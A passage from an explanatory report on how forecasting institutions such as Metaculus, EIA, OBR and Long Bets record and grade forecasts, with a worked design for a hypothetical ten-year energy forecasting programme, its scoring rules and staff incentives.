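Metaculus keeps a dated history of forecasts and scores them when questions close. It has compared professional forecasters with AI systems in successive quarters, using nearly the same method each time. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, the professionals' lead ranged from 9 to 20 points over the four quarters to mid-2025, so a single quarter's result would have been a poor guide to the others.

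In two other arrangements, outsiders grade the forecasts or keep the record. The Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress, audits the cost and schedule of major US weapons programmes. On the website Long Bets, people make public wagers about the distant future, and the winnings go to charity.

| Programme | What it records | When it reviews | Who grades | What can change afterwards |
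|---|---|---|---|---|
| EIA | Projections under fixed assumptions | Usually every two years | Its own staff | Model and inputs |
| OBR | Central forecasts and ranges | Every year, by law | Its own staff | Equations and research priorities |
| Weapons audits | Cost and schedule estimates | Every year | Congress's auditors | Plans and funding |
| LEAP | Probabilities from the same panel | When questions come due or return | The institute's researchers | Panel members' own forecasts |
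| Metaculus | Every revision of a probability | When a question closes | The site's staff | Forecasters' scores and habits |
| Long Bets | Names, reasons and stakes | On the due date | The site's organisers | Reputations |

Weapons audits are the reviews most independent of the forecasters, but readers can learn little about calibration from cost estimates without probabilities. Long Bets keeps a clear record of each argument, but most people make too few bets for anyone to judge their calibration.

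### The National Academies' plan for continuous forecasting

In 2010 the US National Academies, which advise the government on science, studied how to replace occasional technology forecasts with a "persistent forecasting system". One component could be the Delphi method, in which experts answer questions anonymously, see a summary of the group's answers and reasons, and then revise their answers. The Academies' *Existing Technology Forecasting Methodologies* suggests repeating such surveys at regular intervals or whenever the underlying data change.

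The same chapter argues that a forecast can succeed without being accurate, and that it is better to ask whether it led to a better decision. This is reasonable for a government deciding what to fund, since a forecast can prompt action that prevents the problem it predicts. But decisions are harder to grade than forecasts. An agency that prepares for a new weapon that never appears may have been prudent or wrong, and only a recorded probability would help a reviewer decide which. A system that tracked only usefulness could run for decades without anyone learning whether its 70% forecasts came true 70% of the time.

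By 2016, the intelligence research agency IARPA had started two programmes that covered parts of the idea. One scanned scientific papers and patents for emerging technologies, and the other combined experts' judgements to forecast milestones. *Current and Potential Use of Technology Forecasting Tools in the Federal Government* (Sylak-Glassman, Williams and Gupta, 2016) describes what staff at 11 federal agencies said they needed. They wanted help tracking existing technologies more than they wanted forecasts, partly because they already had too much to read. They distrusted automated tools and insisted that analysts interpret the results. They also wanted alerts when a measurement passed a preset threshold, which would suit the leading indicators described earlier. Sylak-Glassman and her colleagues concluded that no single tool was likely to meet every agency's needs.

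### A programme for ten-year forecasts

Suppose the energy agency starts a programme in January 2027 to forecast 30 quantities, such as the price of a battery type or the number of heat pumps in use. Every January, its forecasters predict each quantity's value at the end of the first, third, fifth and tenth years. For each prediction, they give a median and a range that they think has an 80% chance of containing the result. The agency chooses the quantities in advance and keeps them even if a technology fails. The table counts one combined forecast per quantity and horizon.

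| Graded by | 1-year forecasts | 3-year forecasts | 5-year forecasts | 10-year forecasts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2030 | 90 | 30 | 0 | 0 | 120 |
| January 2032 | 150 | 90 | 30 | 0 | 270 |
| January 2037 | 300 | 240 | 180 | 30 | 750 |

After three years, the agency has graded 120 of its 360 forecasts. These cover only 90 outcomes, because the first three-year forecasts and the third set of one-year forecasts are both for the end of 2029. This overlap lets reviewers compare two horizons on the same outcomes. By January 2037, they can compare all four horizons on the values at the end of 2036.

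The 120 forecasts provide less information than 120 independent forecasts would. If outcomes within a year have a correlation of 0.1 and different years are independent, the 90 one-year forecasts provide about as much information as 23 independent ones, and the 30 three-year forecasts about as much as eight. The one-year forecasts are enough to detect a problem if their 80% ranges contain only half of the outcomes, but probably not if they contain 65%. In 2030 the agency should therefore correct only large errors and treat smaller ones as provisional.

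Hindcasts can provide some evidence about ten-year forecasts immediately. If ten of the quantities have 30 years of data, and the method needs five yearly changes to estimate a trend, each record yields 15 ten-year hindcasts, or 150 in total. But these overlap heavily, as Farmer and Lafond's did, because each record has room for only two separate ten-year periods. Hindcasts also test only the formula, not people's judgment, because people already know what happened. *AI forecasting in 2026* warns that information about the outcome can also leak into tests of AI forecasters on past events.

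If the agency replaces its model in 2031, it should run the new model on the data available in each earlier year before applying corrections from the old model's record. It should also ask forecasters to revise their 2036 forecasts every January, and keep the originals. A large revision after two years suggests that the original forecast may be wrong, though the agency can't measure the error until 2037.

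The agency can protect the record by depositing a dated copy of each round with a national archive or another outside body and adding corrections as separate entries. A fixed publication date for the reviews also helps, because a government might prefer to delay a review that could damage it politically. According to Schomberg, one economist estimated that a cut of 0.1–0.2 percentage points in the OBR's growth forecast could cost the public finances £9–18 billion a year.

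### Staff time and incentives

The programme need not take much staff time. If ten forecasters spend 20 minutes a year on each quantity, the judge spends an hour on each, and everyone attends a two-day review, the total is about 280 hours, or a sixth of a full-time job. Vague questions would take far more time to assess. At 15 minutes each, Kott and Perconti's 637 assessments would take about 160 hours for only 81 forecasts. Even the OBR, whose main job is forecasting, concentrates its limited resources on improving the parts of its forecast that matter most.

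Choosing questions that are easy to grade favours subjects that someone already measures. The agency might track battery prices closely and miss a new way to store heat. It could add a few important questions that need a judge to grade them, and at each review list developments that none of its questions covered. The list would not produce a score, but it would show whether the programme keeps missing the same kind of change.

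Reviews can also make forecasters too cautious. If managers complain whenever a result falls outside the 80% range, staff will widen their ranges until nothing can. A better penalty for such ranges is

width of the range + 10 × distance by which the outcome falls outside it

If a battery costs $110, a range of $60–100 gets a penalty of 140, made up of 40 for its width and 100 for missing the result by $10. A range of $20–180 contains the result but gets a penalty of 160 for its width. Forecasters minimise their expected penalty by giving a range where they believe the result has a 10% chance of falling below it and a 10% chance of falling above it.

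Institutions can avoid embarrassment more simply by denying that they make forecasts. In the foreword to its *Annual Energy Outlook 2026* (2026), EIA says the report is "not a set of predictions". EIA has a good reason to say this, since it does not try to predict new laws. But readers will still use the numbers to plan, so checking how far the numbers are from actual outcomes is still worthwhile.

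Competition can have the opposite effect and reward extreme forecasts. Suppose ten analysts all believe that an event has a 70% chance, and the one with the best Brier score wins a bonus. If they all say 70%, they tie, and each has a one-in-ten chance of winning the bonus in a random draw. If one analyst says 100% while the others say 70%, that analyst wins outright 70% of the time. The prize therefore encourages exaggeration even though the Brier score is a proper scoring rule. Paying each analyst according to their own score avoids this problem.

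Bonuses for ten-year forecasts are weak incentives if staff lose them when they leave. If only about 20% stay for ten years, as in the earlier example, a promised £1,000 is worth about £200 on average. If staff also value money 5% less for each year they wait, it is worth only about £120 today. Paying former staff too raises this to about £610, but the agency has to keep their details and set the money aside. It could also pay smaller bonuses for one-year and three-year results, although these may reward skills that matter less over ten years. Nobody should earn a bonus on an outcome they can influence, so an official who will be paid if a battery factory opens late should not handle its permits.
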